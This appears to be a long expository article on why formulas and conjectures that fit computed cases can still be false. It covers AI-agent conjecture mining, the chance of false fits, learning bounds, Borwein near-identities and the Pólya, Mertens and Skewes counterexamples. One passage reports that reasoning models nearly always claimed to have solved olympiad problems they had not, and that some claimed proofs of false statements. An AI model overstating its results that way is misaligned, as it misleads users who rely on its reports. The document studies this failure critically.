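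Zeng and colleagues ran PatternMiner on five problems from a 2000 survey by the combinatorialist Richard Stanley. All five concern numbers that are, or seem to be, nonnegative, even though their formulas contain minus signs. Mathematicians would like to know what these numbers count, because that would show why they cannot be negative.

| Problem | Sessions | New theorem | Refuted or open |
|---|---|---|---|
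| Kronecker coefficients | 17 | None | Refuted: an inequality on the two largest parts |
| Schubert structure constants | 61 | A limit on one kind of test for zeros; an inequality that settles two conjectures from 2026 | Open: what the constants count |
| Character-table row sums | 33 | A fast way to compute some of the sums | Refuted: a learned matching rule |
| Kazhdan–Lusztig coefficients | 62 | Limits on where combinatorial invariance could first fail | Open: two proposed bounds |
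| Monomial immanants | 32 | Coefficients are never negative for a new family of partitions | Open: the general question |

The Kronecker study is an example of this loop. A *partition* of n is a way to write n as a sum of positive whole numbers, such as 3 = 2 + 1. Any three partitions of the same n determine a number called a Kronecker coefficient, and the agent tried to predict when it is zero. It trained small decision trees on all 1,095 triples of partitions with n from 3 to 7. On triples with n = 8 and 9, the trees were right 89% of the time. They relied mostly on the largest number in each partition, which led the agent to an inequality that mathematicians already knew. It concerns the three sums that remain after removing the largest number from each partition. If the coefficient is positive, none of these sums is larger than the other two combined.

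This inequality cannot explain the zeros that satisfy it. The agent looked at those that the trees still predicted correctly and noticed that the second-largest parts also seemed to matter. It therefore tried a natural extension, the same rule with the two largest parts removed, but a few lines of computation showed that the new rule was false. Up to n = 9, it predicted that 4,014 coefficients were zero, and 1,344 of them were positive. It fails even at n = 3, for the partitions 1 + 1 + 1, 2 + 1 and 2 + 1. Removing two parts from each leaves 1, 0 and 0. Since 1 is bigger than 0 + 0, the rule predicts a coefficient of zero, but the coefficient is 1.

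Another pattern from the same study weakened more gradually. If you count the distinct part sizes in each of the three partitions and add up the counts, a higher total usually goes with a larger coefficient. Zeng and colleagues found that when two triples' totals differed by at least four, the triple with the higher total had the smaller coefficient in 0.44% of comparisons at n = 10 and 11 and in 1.41% at n = 15. When the totals differed by one, this happened in 18.86% and 25.48% of comparisons, respectively. The pattern was less reliable at the larger size for every difference they tabulated, and they present it only as an empirical tendency.

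The row-sum study failed more like the knot conjecture did. To show that a sum of positive and negative terms is never negative, one can match each negative term with a different positive term that cancels it. For one restricted family, the terms correspond to *tableaux*, diagrams of boxes filled with numbers. The agent trained a simple scoring rule to choose a positive partner for each negative tableau. On the 22 negative tableaux in the training set, the rule never gave two of them the same partner. On 17 negative tableaux from partitions it had not trained on, it produced five such collisions, compared with a median of four for scoring rules with random weights.

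An exhaustive search found a valid matching for all 50 negative tableaux in the family, but those 50 pairs prove nothing about other tableaux. For Zeng and colleagues, the hardest step was getting from a rule fitted to a finite table to one that pairs tableaux of every size. They also needed a proof that the rule never gives two tableaux the same partner. PatternMiner did not find such a rule.

In the Schubert study, the agent found a construction that works for every size, but only after researchers intervened. The constants in that study count the *flags* (nested spaces, such as a point on a line in a plane) that satisfy certain conditions. One way to show that a constant is zero is to ignore some of the dimensions and check whether the conditions on the rest contradict each other. The agent kept finding zeros that this test could detect only by keeping five dimensions, then six, then seven,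 and it could have continued adding examples. The researchers told it to look for a construction that covers every size. It found a rule that turns each example into the next larger one and proved that the rule always works, so no fixed number of dimensions is enough for the test to detect every zero.

PatternMiner's immanant study also showed that a classifier can pass an ordinary test set and still fail on hard cases. A classifier with a single threshold had to tell whether a list of numbers came from a known collection of shapes. It was right on all 279 examples in a conventional held-out set but wrong on all 15 examples selected to be difficult. The agent then added 12 training examples and a second level of decisions. The new classifier got 14 of the 15 difficult examples right, though they were no longer a fresh test.

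Zeng and colleagues also tested whether looking inside a trained model helps agents write an explicit rule for the task it has learned. They used a *transformer*, the kind of network that underlies language models, that had learned to choose a swap in a permutation that keeps a Schubert constant positive. Two agents each had an hour to write a rule for choosing the swap. Both saw the same predictions from the transformer, and one also saw how the predictions changed when the researchers replaced the output of individual components of the network. The researchers tested each rule on 249 pairs of new examples. A rule passed a pair if it chose a valid swap for both members. The rule based on predictions alone passed 174 pairs, and the other passed 214. The researchers ran each condition only once, so chance may account for some of the difference. The transformer itself passed 248 pairs, 34 more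 than the better rule.

PatternMiner's theorem on Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials limited where the combinatorial invariance conjecture could first fail, but OpenAI then settled the whole conjecture in September 2026.

### Extending a pattern inside a proof

A language model can also generalize from small cases while reasoning, without training any other model. PatternMiner uses software to check the guess afterwards, but a written proof may have no such check, and the guess can end up as a step in the argument.

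*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models often notice a pattern in small numerical cases and assert that it holds in general. Eleven models each made four attempts at each of the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which all require full proofs, and experienced competitors graded the attempts. The best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven of the eleven scored below 5%. The models nearly always said they had solved the problem.

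One of their examples is an attempt at Problem 2 by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The problem concerns a polynomial of degree n with no repeated roots and a nonzero constant term, where every divisor of a certain smaller degree k has at least one zero coefficient. The task is to prove that some root is not a real number. The model assumed that all the roots were real, then considered only the polynomial with roots 1, 2, 3 and so on up to n. The divisor with roots 1 to k has no zero coefficients, because the roots are all positive and nothing cancels. This contradicts the condition on divisors, and the model declared the theorem proved for every polynomial. But terms can cancel when the roots have mixed signs, as in (x − 1)(x + 1) = x² − 1, which has no x term. A proof has to show that, whatever the roots are, some k of them give a divisor with no zero coefficients.

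Problem 5 is to find every k for which the sum of the kth powers of the numbers C(n, 0), C(n, 1), …, C(n, n) is divisible by n + 1 for every n. The case n = 2 rules out all odd k, because the sum is then 2ᵏ + 2, which is divisible by 3 only when k is even. All even k work, but checking individual cases cannot prove this, however many are checked. DeepSeek-R1 wrongly rejected k = 4 because of an arithmetic error. It found that k = 4 worked up to n = 6, but then calculated the sum at n = 7 as 1,894,391, which is not divisible by 8. The correct sum is 3,395,016, which is divisible by 8.

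Petrov and colleagues point out that extending a pattern may work well enough on problems that ask only for a number. Much of these models' training rewarded correct final answers, which may have encouraged the habit, although they did not test this. They also did not count how often the models extended patterns. They sorted first errors into faulty logic, unjustified assumptions, wrong strategies and miscalculations, and an extended pattern could fall under more than one of these.

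*Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?*, a benchmark paper from March 2026, tests whether models can prove guarantees for route-planning algorithms and counts overgeneralization as a separate type of error. Without outside help, the models failed mainly through logical errors, most often unsupported inference, a step that does not follow from what came before. Errors fell sharply once researchers supplied the relevant lemmas, the intermediate results on which a proof relies.

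Strong models have since become much better at olympiad problems. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) covers five models on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, whose problems appeared after the models' training ended. A solution earned 7 points if it was complete and 0 if any essential step lacked a proof, so a solution that relied on an unproved pattern from small cases would have earned 0. Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems, both in its maker's coding agent and in AutoFyn, the agent system the report describes. The weaker models failed Problem 3 in all 18 of their runs in those two setups.

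Olympiad problems usually ask for proofs of true statements, though, and machine-made conjectures are often false. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) describes a test that is closer to this situation. Each question asks a model to try to prove a claim that a recent paper has refuted, often a conjecture that mathematicians had seriously proposed. Any response that claims a proof must be wrong, so a grader can score it without following the mathematics. On the August 2026 questions, GPT-6.1 Sol never claimed to have proved a false statement, and on a companion test it labelled all its wrong answers as guesses. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, sometimes claimed incorrect proofs.

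## Why false formulas fit the computed cases

A program that tests enough formulas against the same data will find some false ones that fit by chance, and a short calculation gives a rough estimate of their number.

Suppose a program tests M false formulas on n cases, and each formula has probability p of agreeing with any one case by chance. If the cases are independent, a formula agrees with all n of them with probability pⁿ, so the expected number of false formulas that fit every case is M × pⁿ. For a yes/no property that each false formula gets right half the time, a million formulas would produce about 977 perfect fits on 10 cases and about one on 20. On 40 cases, the expected number is about 0.000001.

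Many false laws agree with far more than half the cases. The table gives the number of independent cases needed to bring the expected number of false fits below one.

| Chance of agreeing with one case | Cases needed, a million formulas | Cases needed, a billion formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 132 | 197 |
| 0.99 | 1,375 | 2,062 |
| 0.999 | 13,809 | 20,713 |

Trying a thousand times as many formulas raises the requirement by only half. It matters much more how rarely the false formulas fail.

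The n in this estimate can also be much smaller than the number of cases in the table. Only graphs that have property A test a conjecture of the form "if a graph has property A, then it has property B", and 3,845 of AutoGraphForge's 6,522 surviving conjectures have this form. Pastorek warns that an equation between invariants that few graphs satisfy can, by coincidence, hold for exactly the test graphs that belong to a class. For that reason, AutoGraphForge takes its list of known characterizations of graph classes from textbooks, not from the data.

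### Matching digits

When a program looks for a formula for a constant, each digit acts as a case with p = 1/10. Suppose it tries 10⁹ expressions whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the constant lies in the same interval. Each expression has about a 1 in 10⁸ chance of matching the constant to eight digits, so about 10 expressions match by accident. At ten digits the expected number is 0.1, and at 20 digits it is 10⁻¹¹. Specifying one of the 10⁹ expressions takes nine digits, so a nine-digit match is about what we would expect by chance.

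That arithmetic does not account for unequal numbers that are close for a mathematical reason. Borwein and Borwein (1992), in *Strange Series and High Precision Fraud*, list twelve formulas for infinite sums and invite the reader to identify the true ones. Five are exact. The other seven are false but correct to 30, 99, 240, 267, at least 18,000, at least half a billion and at least 42 billion digits.

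The formulas' appearance does little to show which ones are exact. If we divide the number of odd digits in 2ⁿ by 2ⁿ and add up the results for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the total is exactly 1/9. The corresponding formula for even digits is correct to only 30 digits.

### One coincidence, 267 digits

The false formula with 267 correct digits gives 1/81 as the value of a sum over all positive integers n. Each term is n times tanh π (about 0.99627), rounded down to a whole number and then divided by 10ⁿ.

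Since tanh π is a little less than 1, n × tanh π is a little less than n. It rounds down to n − 1 as long as the shortfall, about 0.003728 × n, is less than 1. The shortfall is 0.999 at n = 268 and 1.003 at n = 269, where the product rounds down to 267 instead of 268. If every product rounded down to n − 1, the terms would be (n − 1)/10ⁿ, which add up to exactly 1/81. The true sum therefore starts to differ from 1/81 only around the 269th decimal place.

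The 267 digits all match for the same reason, which is that tanh π lies less than 1/268 below a whole number. About one constant in 268 does, so the agreement is much weaker evidence than 267 independent matches, which would rule out coincidence. The five agreements with the doubling rule for the circle also had a single cause. The estimate M × pⁿ treats agreements like these as independent, so it can be far too optimistic.

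The formula with half a billion correct digits works the same way, with a constant closer to an integer. The number e raised to the power π√163/3 is about 640320.0000000006, so n times this number rounds down to 640320 × n until n exceeds 1.65 billion.

The most accurate of the false formulas is based on the bell-shaped curve e^(−x²), which has area √π under it. You can estimate this area by cutting it into strips of width h and adding up width times height. *Dubious Identities* (Bradshaw and Vignat, 2023) explains that the formula is an estimate of this kind with h = 1/100,000. The error for this curve is roughly 2√π × e^(−π²/h²), which shrinks very fast as the strips get thinner. With h = 1 the strips give 1.77264, while √π is 1.77245. With h = 1/2 the error is already about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. With h = 1/100,000, more than 42 billion digits are correct, and finding the first wrong one by adding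 up the series would require terms out to about n = 31 billion.

Testing to 2,000 digits, the most that Raayoni and colleagues used for the Ramanujan Machine's formulas, would have exposed four of the seven false formulas but not the other three. The Borweins built these seven deliberately, using theory that predicts where near-misses occur, so they are little evidence of how often a blind search would find one. They do show that no fixed number of digits is a safe threshold.

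### How bad can a formula that fits be?

Learning theory, the mathematics of generalizing from examples, turns the estimate around. It asks how often a formula that fits every case in a sample can fail elsewhere. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009), a set of class notes, gives the derivation. Call a formula bad if it fails in more than a share ε of all cases. The probability that a bad formula agrees with n randomly drawn cases is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is no more than e^(−εn). With M formulas, the probability that any bad one fits the sample is at most M × e^(−εn). Set this equal to a small number δ and solve for ε. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every formula that fits all n cases satisfies

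error ≤ (ln M + ln(1/δ))/n,

where the error is the share of all cases in which the formula fails, and ln is the natural logarithm. For a million formulas, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 cases, this is (13.8 + 3.0)/1000, or about 1.7%. The bound covers all the fitting formulas at once, so it doesn't matter how the program chose among them.

This falls short for machine-made conjectures because it requires the checked cases to be a random sample of the ones that matter. A checked range of whole numbers starts at the small end, and there is no way to draw a whole number at random so that all of them are equally likely. Tables of graphs aren't random samples either. In one run of AutoGraphForge, 3,959 candidates held on all 1,554 graphs in the working table. Further testing refuted 1,249 of them, and Pastorek credits 865 of the refutations to families of extreme graphs, which a random draw would rarely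 produce.

The other problem would remain even with a perfect random sample. The bound limits the share of failures, while a universal claim allows none. A failure rate of 1.7% would mean 17,000 counterexamples in every million cases. To rule out even one counterexample in a set of N cases, the bound must fall below 1/N, which takes more than N × (ln M + ln(1/δ)) draws. For a million cases and a million formulas, that is nearly 17 million draws, so it would be easier to check every case. For an infinite set, no finite number of draws is enough.

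### Monster conjectures

A program that may use many terms and constants can nearly always find a bound that fits tightly. Pastorek calls the result a "monster conjecture", a name taken from Davila's work on Graffiti³, and gives this example:

α ≤ 0.31Δ + 0.42ν − 0.07m + 1.8.

Here α is the independence number, Δ the largest number of neighbours of any vertex, ν the matching number and m the number of edges. A fitted line has two adjustable constants and is generally exact on at least two graphs. This bound has four constants, so fitting generally makes it exact on at least four graphs. Being exact on four graphs is therefore not evidence that the bound is good.

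There are also many such bounds. AutoGraphForge has 45 numerical invariants, including α, so there are 13,244 ways to choose three others to bound it. If each of the four constants can take 100 values, there are about 1.3 × 10¹² formulas, compared with 440,000 for formulas with one invariant and two constants. AutoGraphForge's original table had 337 graphs. If they were a random sample, then with δ = 0.05 the learning bound would allow a failure rate of about 9% for the three-invariant formulas and 5% for the one-invariant formulas.

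The usual remedy is to prefer short formulas. The program described in *Graffiti3* ranks its candidates by explicit simplicity criteria and keeps only a limited library. Each candidate remains provisional until it survives a targeted counterexample search or someone proves it.

### What short formulas buy

Fitting the computed cases is better evidence for a short formula than for a long one, because far fewer short formulas might fit by luck. With 20 symbols, one can write at most 3.2 million formulas of length five but about 10²⁶ of length twenty. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) gives a version of the learning bound that penalizes a formula according to how many formulas have the same length. For 1,000 random cases and δ = 0.05, the bound is 2.2% for formulas of five symbols, 6.9% for twenty and 16% for fifty. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011)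 argues that this kind of counting comes surprisingly close to a mathematical justification of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler hypotheses.

Experiments with number sequences partly support the advice. Gauthier, Olšák and Urban (2023), in *Alien Coding*, trained a system to write programs that reproduce sequences in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, and kept the shortest and the fastest program for each. For 40,577 of the sequences, the encyclopedia has 100 further terms that the programs had not needed to match. Among programs that finished in time, 90.57% of the shortest also produced the further terms, compared with 77.51% of the fastest. Nearly one in ten of the shortest programs that finished therefore matched the listed terms but got later ones wrong. The comparison between shortest and fastest is imperfect because 14,701 of the shortest programs and 11,056 of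 the fastest ran out of time, so the two percentages cover different sequences.

A common error was to rely on an approximation to a number such as π. For example, replacing π with 355/113 gives the correct whole-number part of n × π for every n from 1 to 112, but at n = 113 it gives 355 instead of 354.

*The program is still there* (Silva, 2026) uses a stricter test. A program must reproduce the terms given to the search and take fewer bits than those terms do. The search must also predict a block of further terms that Silva held back. If the held-back terms were random, Silva would expect fewer than 0.0004 lucky passes in total across the 3,914 sequences tested. As a control, Silva shuffled the terms of 321 sequences. The test accepted none of the 201 that shuffling had made irregular and six of the other 120, all of them nearly constant or strongly biased.

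In the main run, 2,383 sequences passed. For another 17, the search found a short enough program that fitted, but it predicted the held-back terms wrongly. These failures made up only 0.7% of the short programs that fitted. The length requirement also excluded 27 sequences whose programs predicted the held-back terms correctly but were too long. One of these sequences records whether the number of divisors of n is odd or even, and its program exceeded the limit by 0.45 bits.

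Silva's calculation of the chance of a lucky match assumes that the held-back terms are unrelated to the earlier ones. But a false rule can also pass the test because it closely approximates the true one. For example, Silva's test would hold back the last quarter of the first 268 values of n × tanh π, rounded down. The rule n − 1 is short, fits the first 201 values and correctly predicts the other 67, but fails on the 269th.

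Whether a formula counts as short also depends on the language it is written in. Giving a complicated operation its own symbol shortens every formula that uses it but makes none of them more likely to be true. As *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) points out, the sample size that learning theory requires depends only on the class of hypotheses chosen.

And sometimes the longer formula is the true one. For 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions in the circle, a program could propose 2ⁿ⁻¹, or it could propose

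(n⁴ − 6n³ + 23n² − 18n + 24)/24.

This polynomial has five coefficients, and some polynomial with five coefficients passes through any five values, so its fit is not evidence that it is correct. A program that selects short formulas would discard it. However, it is the expanded form of 1 + C(n, 2) + C(n, 4), which is correct for every n.

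## Conjectures about primes and factors that fail only at huge numbers

The Borweins designed their false formulas to agree with billions of digits. Some false conjectures about whole numbers have lasted almost as long, though nobody designed them to. One is about whether numbers tend to have an odd or an even count of prime factors, another limits the size of a running total called the Mertens function, and a third compares the number of primes up to x with a smooth estimate. Each held in every case anyone had computed before mathematicians proved it false. Nobody has yet found a specific counterexample to the second or third.

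### Pólya's question about prime factors

Every positive whole number has either an even or an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three, 10 = 2 × 5 has two, and 1 has none, which counts as even. Let L(x) be the number of whole numbers from 1 to x with an even count minus the number with an odd count. Up to 10, the count is even for 1, 4, 6, 9 and 10 and odd for 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8, so L(10) = 0.

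George Pólya observed in 1919 that L(x) was never positive from x = 2 up to about 1,500. Mathematicians usually call the claim that this holds for every x from 2 onward the Pólya conjecture. Martin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *An annotated bibliography for comparative prime number theory*, object to the name because Pólya posed and studied the problem without making a definite conjecture, and "probably found it unlikely to be true". The question mattered because if L(x) never rose above zero, the Riemann hypothesis, already a famous open problem about primes in 1919, would be true.

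The pattern looks stronger in a longer table. Counting repeated prime factors, the numbers from 1 to n with an even number of prime factors are exactly as common as those with an odd number when n is 2, 4, 6, 10, 16, 26, 40, 96 and 586. After that, the odd group stays strictly ahead for more than 900 million values of n.

C. Brian Haselgrove disproved the claim in 1958 without finding a number at which it fails. He used a formula that approximates L(x) at sizes where nobody could count factors directly, and showed that L(x) must be positive for infinitely many x. He estimated that the claim fails near 10³⁶¹. In 1960 R. Sherman Lehman found a much smaller counterexample, 906,180,359, and in 1980 Minoru Tanaka showed that the smallest is 906,150,257, which is below Haselgrove's estimate by a factor of about 10³⁵².

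The failure is also small. The even cases are ahead for most of the next 338,000 numbers, but never by more than 829 out of 906 million numbers counted. Then the odd cases overtake them again. Someone who sampled a thousand random values of x below a billion would most likely have missed the failure, which takes up about one part in 3,000 of that range.

### Mertens and the square-root limit

Franz Mertens studied a similar total that leaves out numbers divisible by the square of a prime. The Möbius function μ(n) is 0 for those numbers. For all others, it is +1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The Mertens function M(x) is the sum of μ(n) for every n up to x. The first ten values of μ are 1, −1, −1, 0, −1, 1, −1, 0, 0 and 1, so M(10) = −1.

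In 1897 Mertens published a table up to 10,000 and proposed that |M(x)| < √x for every x above 1. The bound √x is about the size of the difference between heads and tails in x tosses of a fair coin. Thomas Stieltjes had told a colleague in 1885 that M(x)/√x stays between fixed limits, and claimed a proof that never appeared. Robert von Sterneck, who extended the tables, proposed that |M(x)| stays below √x/2 once x passes 200. This stronger conjecture first fails at x = 7,725,038,629, where M(x) is 43,947 and √x/2 is about 43,946.1.

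Mertens's own limit has never failed in a computed case. Hurst (2016), in *Computations of the Mertens Function and Improved Bounds on the Mertens Conjecture*, calculated M(x) for every x up to 10¹⁶. *A round of Pintz to celebrate oscillations in sums* (2025) cites the result that |M(x)| ≤ 0.571√x, which holds from x = 33 to the end of that range. The paper starts the range at x = 2, but M(5) = −2 gives a ratio of 0.894. Someone looking only at the table might have thought Mertens's limit could be tightened.

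Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the conjecture in 1985. They showed that M(x)/√x rises above 1.06 for some x and falls below −1.009 for others. Hurst has since extended these bounds to 1.826 and −1.837. None of this work gives a specific x at which the conjecture fails, and the first failure could lie anywhere between 10¹⁶ and a number with about 8.5 quintillion digits.

### Primes and the logarithmic integral

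Let π(x) be the number of primes up to x. Near a large number t, about one number in every ln t is prime, so adding up 1/ln t from 0 to x gives an estimate of π(x). This estimate is called the *logarithmic integral*, li(x). Carl Friedrich Gauss noticed that it always came out too high. At x = 10¹⁰ there are 455,052,511 primes, and *Prime Number Races* gives the overestimate as 3,103.

According to Revers (2025), in *New bounds in R.S. Lehman's estimates for the difference π(x) − li(x)*, Gauss checked the inequality π(x) < li(x) up to 3,000,000. Computers have since confirmed it for every x up to 10¹⁹. But J. E. Littlewood had already proved in 1914 that π(x) − li(x) changes sign infinitely often, so the prime count π(x) repeatedly rises above the estimate li(x) and falls below it again. His proof gave no indication of where π(x) first exceeds li(x).

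Stanley Skewes gave the first upper bound in 1933, assuming the Riemann hypothesis. *Fun With Very Large Numbers* (2011) writes it as e raised to the power e raised to the power e⁷⁹, roughly 10 to the power 10 to the power 10³⁴. In 1955 Skewes proved a larger bound without the assumption, with 964 in place of the final 34.

In 1966 Lehman, who had found the explicit failure of Pólya's claim, brought the bound down to about 10¹¹⁶⁵. He averaged π(x) − li(x), suitably scaled, over a narrow window, using a bell-shaped curve to give the centre more weight. If the average is positive, π(x) must exceed li(x) somewhere in the window. Nobody can count primes that far out, but the average can be estimated from the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which computers can calculate, with an error that Lehman bounded. Lehman used 12,500 zeros to find a sign change. Te Riele used 50,000 in 1987 to find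 one near 6.66 × 10³⁷⁰, and around the turn of the century Carter Bays and Richard Hudson used a million to find one near 1.398 × 10³¹⁶. Later work refined the location of that region to about 1.397 × 10³¹⁶.

Chao and Plymen, in *A new bound for the smallest x with π(x) > li(x)*, proved that π(x) exceeds li(x) by more than 3.2 × 10¹⁵¹ somewhere in this region, and that at least 10¹⁵⁴ successive integers there violate Gauss's inequality. The second result follows from the first because π(x) never decreases and li(x) grows by only about 1/728 per integer near 10³¹⁶, so li(x) takes at least about 2.3 × 10¹⁵⁴ steps to close a gap of that size. A run of 10¹⁵⁴ counterexamples is still only about one part in 10¹⁶² of the numbers up to that point, so it would be hard to hit by chance.

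The region near 10³¹⁶ may not be the first where the conjecture fails. Bays and Hudson plotted the difference for more than 10,000 values of x between 10⁶ and 10⁴⁰⁰ and saw earlier candidates near 10¹⁷⁶, 10¹⁷⁹, 10¹⁹⁰, 10²⁶⁰ and 10²⁹⁸. *Prime Number Races* calls their reasons for favouring 10³¹⁶ compelling, while Revers says the question is open. Haselgrove's experience is a reason for caution, although Bays and Hudson looked for earlier failures much more thoroughly than he did.

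### One formula behind all three

These failures have a common mechanism. After scaling, each of the three quantities is approximately a steady term plus an endless sum of waves:

scaled quantity ≈ steady term + sum over γ of h × cos(γ × ln x − φ).

The numbers γ come from the Riemann zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend to complex values of s. The Riemann hypothesis says that every zero of this function, apart from those at the negative even numbers, has real part ½ and so can be written as ½ + iγ, where i is the square root of −1. The smallest positive values of γ are about 14.13, 21.02 and 25.01. Each value contributes a wave of height h, where γ sets how fast the wave oscillates as ln x grows and φ sets where its peaks fall.

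For the zero ρ = ½ + iγ, the height is 2/|ρ| for the prime count, 2/|ρζ′(ρ)| for M(x), and 2|ζ(2ρ)|/|ρζ′(ρ)| for L(x), where ζ′ is the derivative of zeta. The formulas for M(x) and L(x) also need every zero to be simple, meaning that ζ′ is not zero there. The table gives the values for the first zero.

| Scaled quantity | Steady term | Height of first wave | The statement fails when |
|---|---|---|---|
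| L(x)/√x | −0.685 | 0.35 | the waves total more than 0.685 |
| M(x)/√x | 0 | 0.18 | the waves total more than 1 or less than −1 |
| (π(x) − li(x)) × ln x/√x | −1 | 0.14 | the waves total more than 1 |

The steady term for the primes arises because the logarithmic integral estimates the number of primes plus half the number of squares of primes, a third of the number of cubes of primes, and so on. It therefore overestimates the number of primes alone, mainly by half the number of primes up to √x, or about √x/ln x. At x = 10¹⁰ there are 9,592 primes up to √x, and half of that is 4,796. The actual overestimate is 3,103, because the waves push the prime count up at that point.

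For L(x), the steady term is 1/ζ(½), or about −0.685. So Pólya and Gauss saw real tendencies, not coincidences of the kind Guy collected. Numbers with an odd count of prime factors tend to outnumber those with an even count, and li(x) tends to overestimate the number of primes up to x. The error was to conclude that these patterns hold for every x. M(x) has no such tendency, and Mertens's limit held in the table because the waves in M(x) are small and rarely combine.

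The heights of the waves also help to explain why Pólya's claim failed so much sooner than the other two. The first wave in L(x) alone covers half the distance from the steady term to zero. At the peak of the first failure, L(x)/√x was only 0.028, so the waves added up to about 0.71. For the primes, the first 20 waves have a combined height of 0.98, so even if they all peaked at the same x, it would take the 21st to cancel the steady term.

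Waves seldom peak together, and over a long stretch their total has a typical size equal to the square root of half the sum of their squared heights. Revers gives an upper limit of 0.0231 for the sum of 1/γ² over all positive γ, which puts the typical total for the primes at about 0.21. A sign change requires a total almost five times as large.

It must still happen, because the heights decrease so slowly that their sum has no limit. Enough waves peaking together would therefore exceed any threshold. If the numbers γ are *linearly independent*, meaning that whole-number multiples of them never add up to zero unless every multiplier is zero, then any finite set of waves comes as close as we like to peaking together somewhere. Number theorists widely believe that the γ are linearly independent, but the disproofs of the three conjectures do not rely on this.

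### How little a billion cases cover

The waves depend on ln x, so ln x is the natural scale for measuring how much of their behaviour anyone has seen. The slowest wave, with γ = 14.13, completes a cycle each time ln x grows by 2π/14.13, or 0.4445, which multiplies x by about 1.56.

| Value of x | ln x | Cycles of the slowest wave |
|---|---|---|
| 906,150,257 (first failure of Pólya's claim) | 20.6 | 46 |
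| 10⁹ | 20.7 | 47 |
| 10¹⁶ (computed limit for M) | 36.8 | 83 |
| 10¹⁹ (computed limit for π and li) | 43.7 | 98 |
| 1.397 × 10³¹⁶ (known region where π exceeds li) | 728 | 1,638 |
| e raised to 1.96 × 10¹⁹ (upper bound for Mertens) | 1.96 × 10¹⁹ | 4.4 × 10¹⁹ |

The slowest wave completes 47 cycles in the first billion cases. The next 47 take until 10¹⁸, which is a billion times as many cases. Measured in cycles, checking every x up to 10¹⁹ covers 6% of the distance to the known region near 10³¹⁶, and a negligible part of the distance to the upper bound for Mertens. The checked cases are also far from independent, because the waves are almost the same at neighbouring values of x. A trillion consecutive agreements near 10¹⁹ are therefore close to a single observation.

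In 1994 Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak calculated how often π(x) exceeds li(x). Assuming the Riemann hypothesis and the linear independence of the γ, they found that it does so for about 0.00000026 of all x, or one part in 3.8 million. This share is a *logarithmic density*, which measures lengths on the scale of ln x instead of counting integers, because an ordinary percentage may never converge. In an example adapted from Martin and colleagues, numbers with an even number of digits make up about 9% of all numbers up to 1,000 or 100,000, but about 91% up to 10,000 or 1,000,000, and the percentage keeps alternating as the limit grows. On the logarithmic scale their share is exactly one half.

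Rubinstein and Sarnak's figure also shows that the computations were a weak test. On the scale of ln x, the range up to 10¹⁹ has a length of 43.7, and a share of 0.00000026 of that is about 0.00001. If the formula is right, we should expect reversals to take up almost none of the checked range. We would see practically the same table whether π(x) is always smaller or nearly always smaller, so 10¹⁹ confirmations are little help in deciding between the two.

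### Making the waves line up

Computing M(x) case by case will not reach a failure, so mathematicians calculate where the waves should line up. Each wave can be pictured as a clock hand that turns as ln x grows and points straight up when the wave peaks. If 21 hands turned independently, the chance that all of them pointed within 30 degrees of straight up at a random moment would be 1 in 6²¹, or about 1 in 22 quadrillion. Failures don't need such close agreement, because many smaller waves can make up the difference, but a search that stepped through values of ln x would still be very slow.

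Kim and Nguyen (2025), in *On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture*, describe how Odlyzko and te Riele avoided the wait. Let y stand for ln x. A hand points up when γy − φ is close to a whole number of turns. Odlyzko and te Riele encoded these conditions, one for each wave, in a *lattice*, a regular grid of points in a space with about as many dimensions as there are waves. A grid point close to a certain target gives a value of y at which many hands point in nearly the same direction. They found such points with a fast method for finding short vectors in lattices, which Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász had published in 1982. One then adds up the waves at the proposed y and checks whether the total passes 1.

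A 1987 theorem by János Pintz turns such a y into an upper bound on the first failure. Roughly, if the absolute value of a smoothed sum of the waves exceeds 1 at y, then the Mertens conjecture fails somewhere below e raised to y + √y. Applied to the 1985 data, the theorem puts the first failure below e raised to 3.21 × 10⁶⁴. Better searches and a sharper version of the theorem reduced the exponent to 1.59 × 10⁴⁰ in 2006, 1.004 × 10³³ in 2014 and 1.017 × 10²⁹ in 2023.

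Kim and Nguyen reduced the bound to 1.96 × 10¹⁹. Earlier teams had run a lattice method repeatedly, getting one candidate y from each run. Kim and Nguyen instead listed the points near the target in a lattice built from the 140 most important waves. This gave them 17,406 candidates within a few hours on one processor core, and at one of them the smoothed sum was −1.007. They also found near misses, including a sum of −0.9949 at y = 1.386 × 10¹⁹, and they think further searching could lower the bound again.

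Kim and Nguyen's result also counts against a newer conjecture. In 2004 Tadej Kotnik and Jan van de Lune fitted a formula to the computed peaks of |M(x)|/√x and suggested that the peaks grow like ½√(ln ln ln x). At 10¹⁶ the formula gives 0.566, close to the computed maximum of 0.571. It reaches 1 when ln x is about 5.15 × 10²³, so Kotnik and van de Lune predicted the first failure there. Kim and Nguyen's value of ln x is about 26,000 times smaller, and they conclude that this makes the formula much less credible.

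It is less clear how wrong the formula is about the heights themselves. At ln x = 1.96 × 10¹⁹ it gives 0.974, about 3% below the 1.007 that Kim and Nguyen found. Because the triple logarithm grows so slowly, a small error in the height moves the predicted location by an enormous factor. Rival conjectures replace the square root with the power 1 or 5/4, and the computed range is much too short to distinguish them.

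### After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers written by different groups had accepted the proof.

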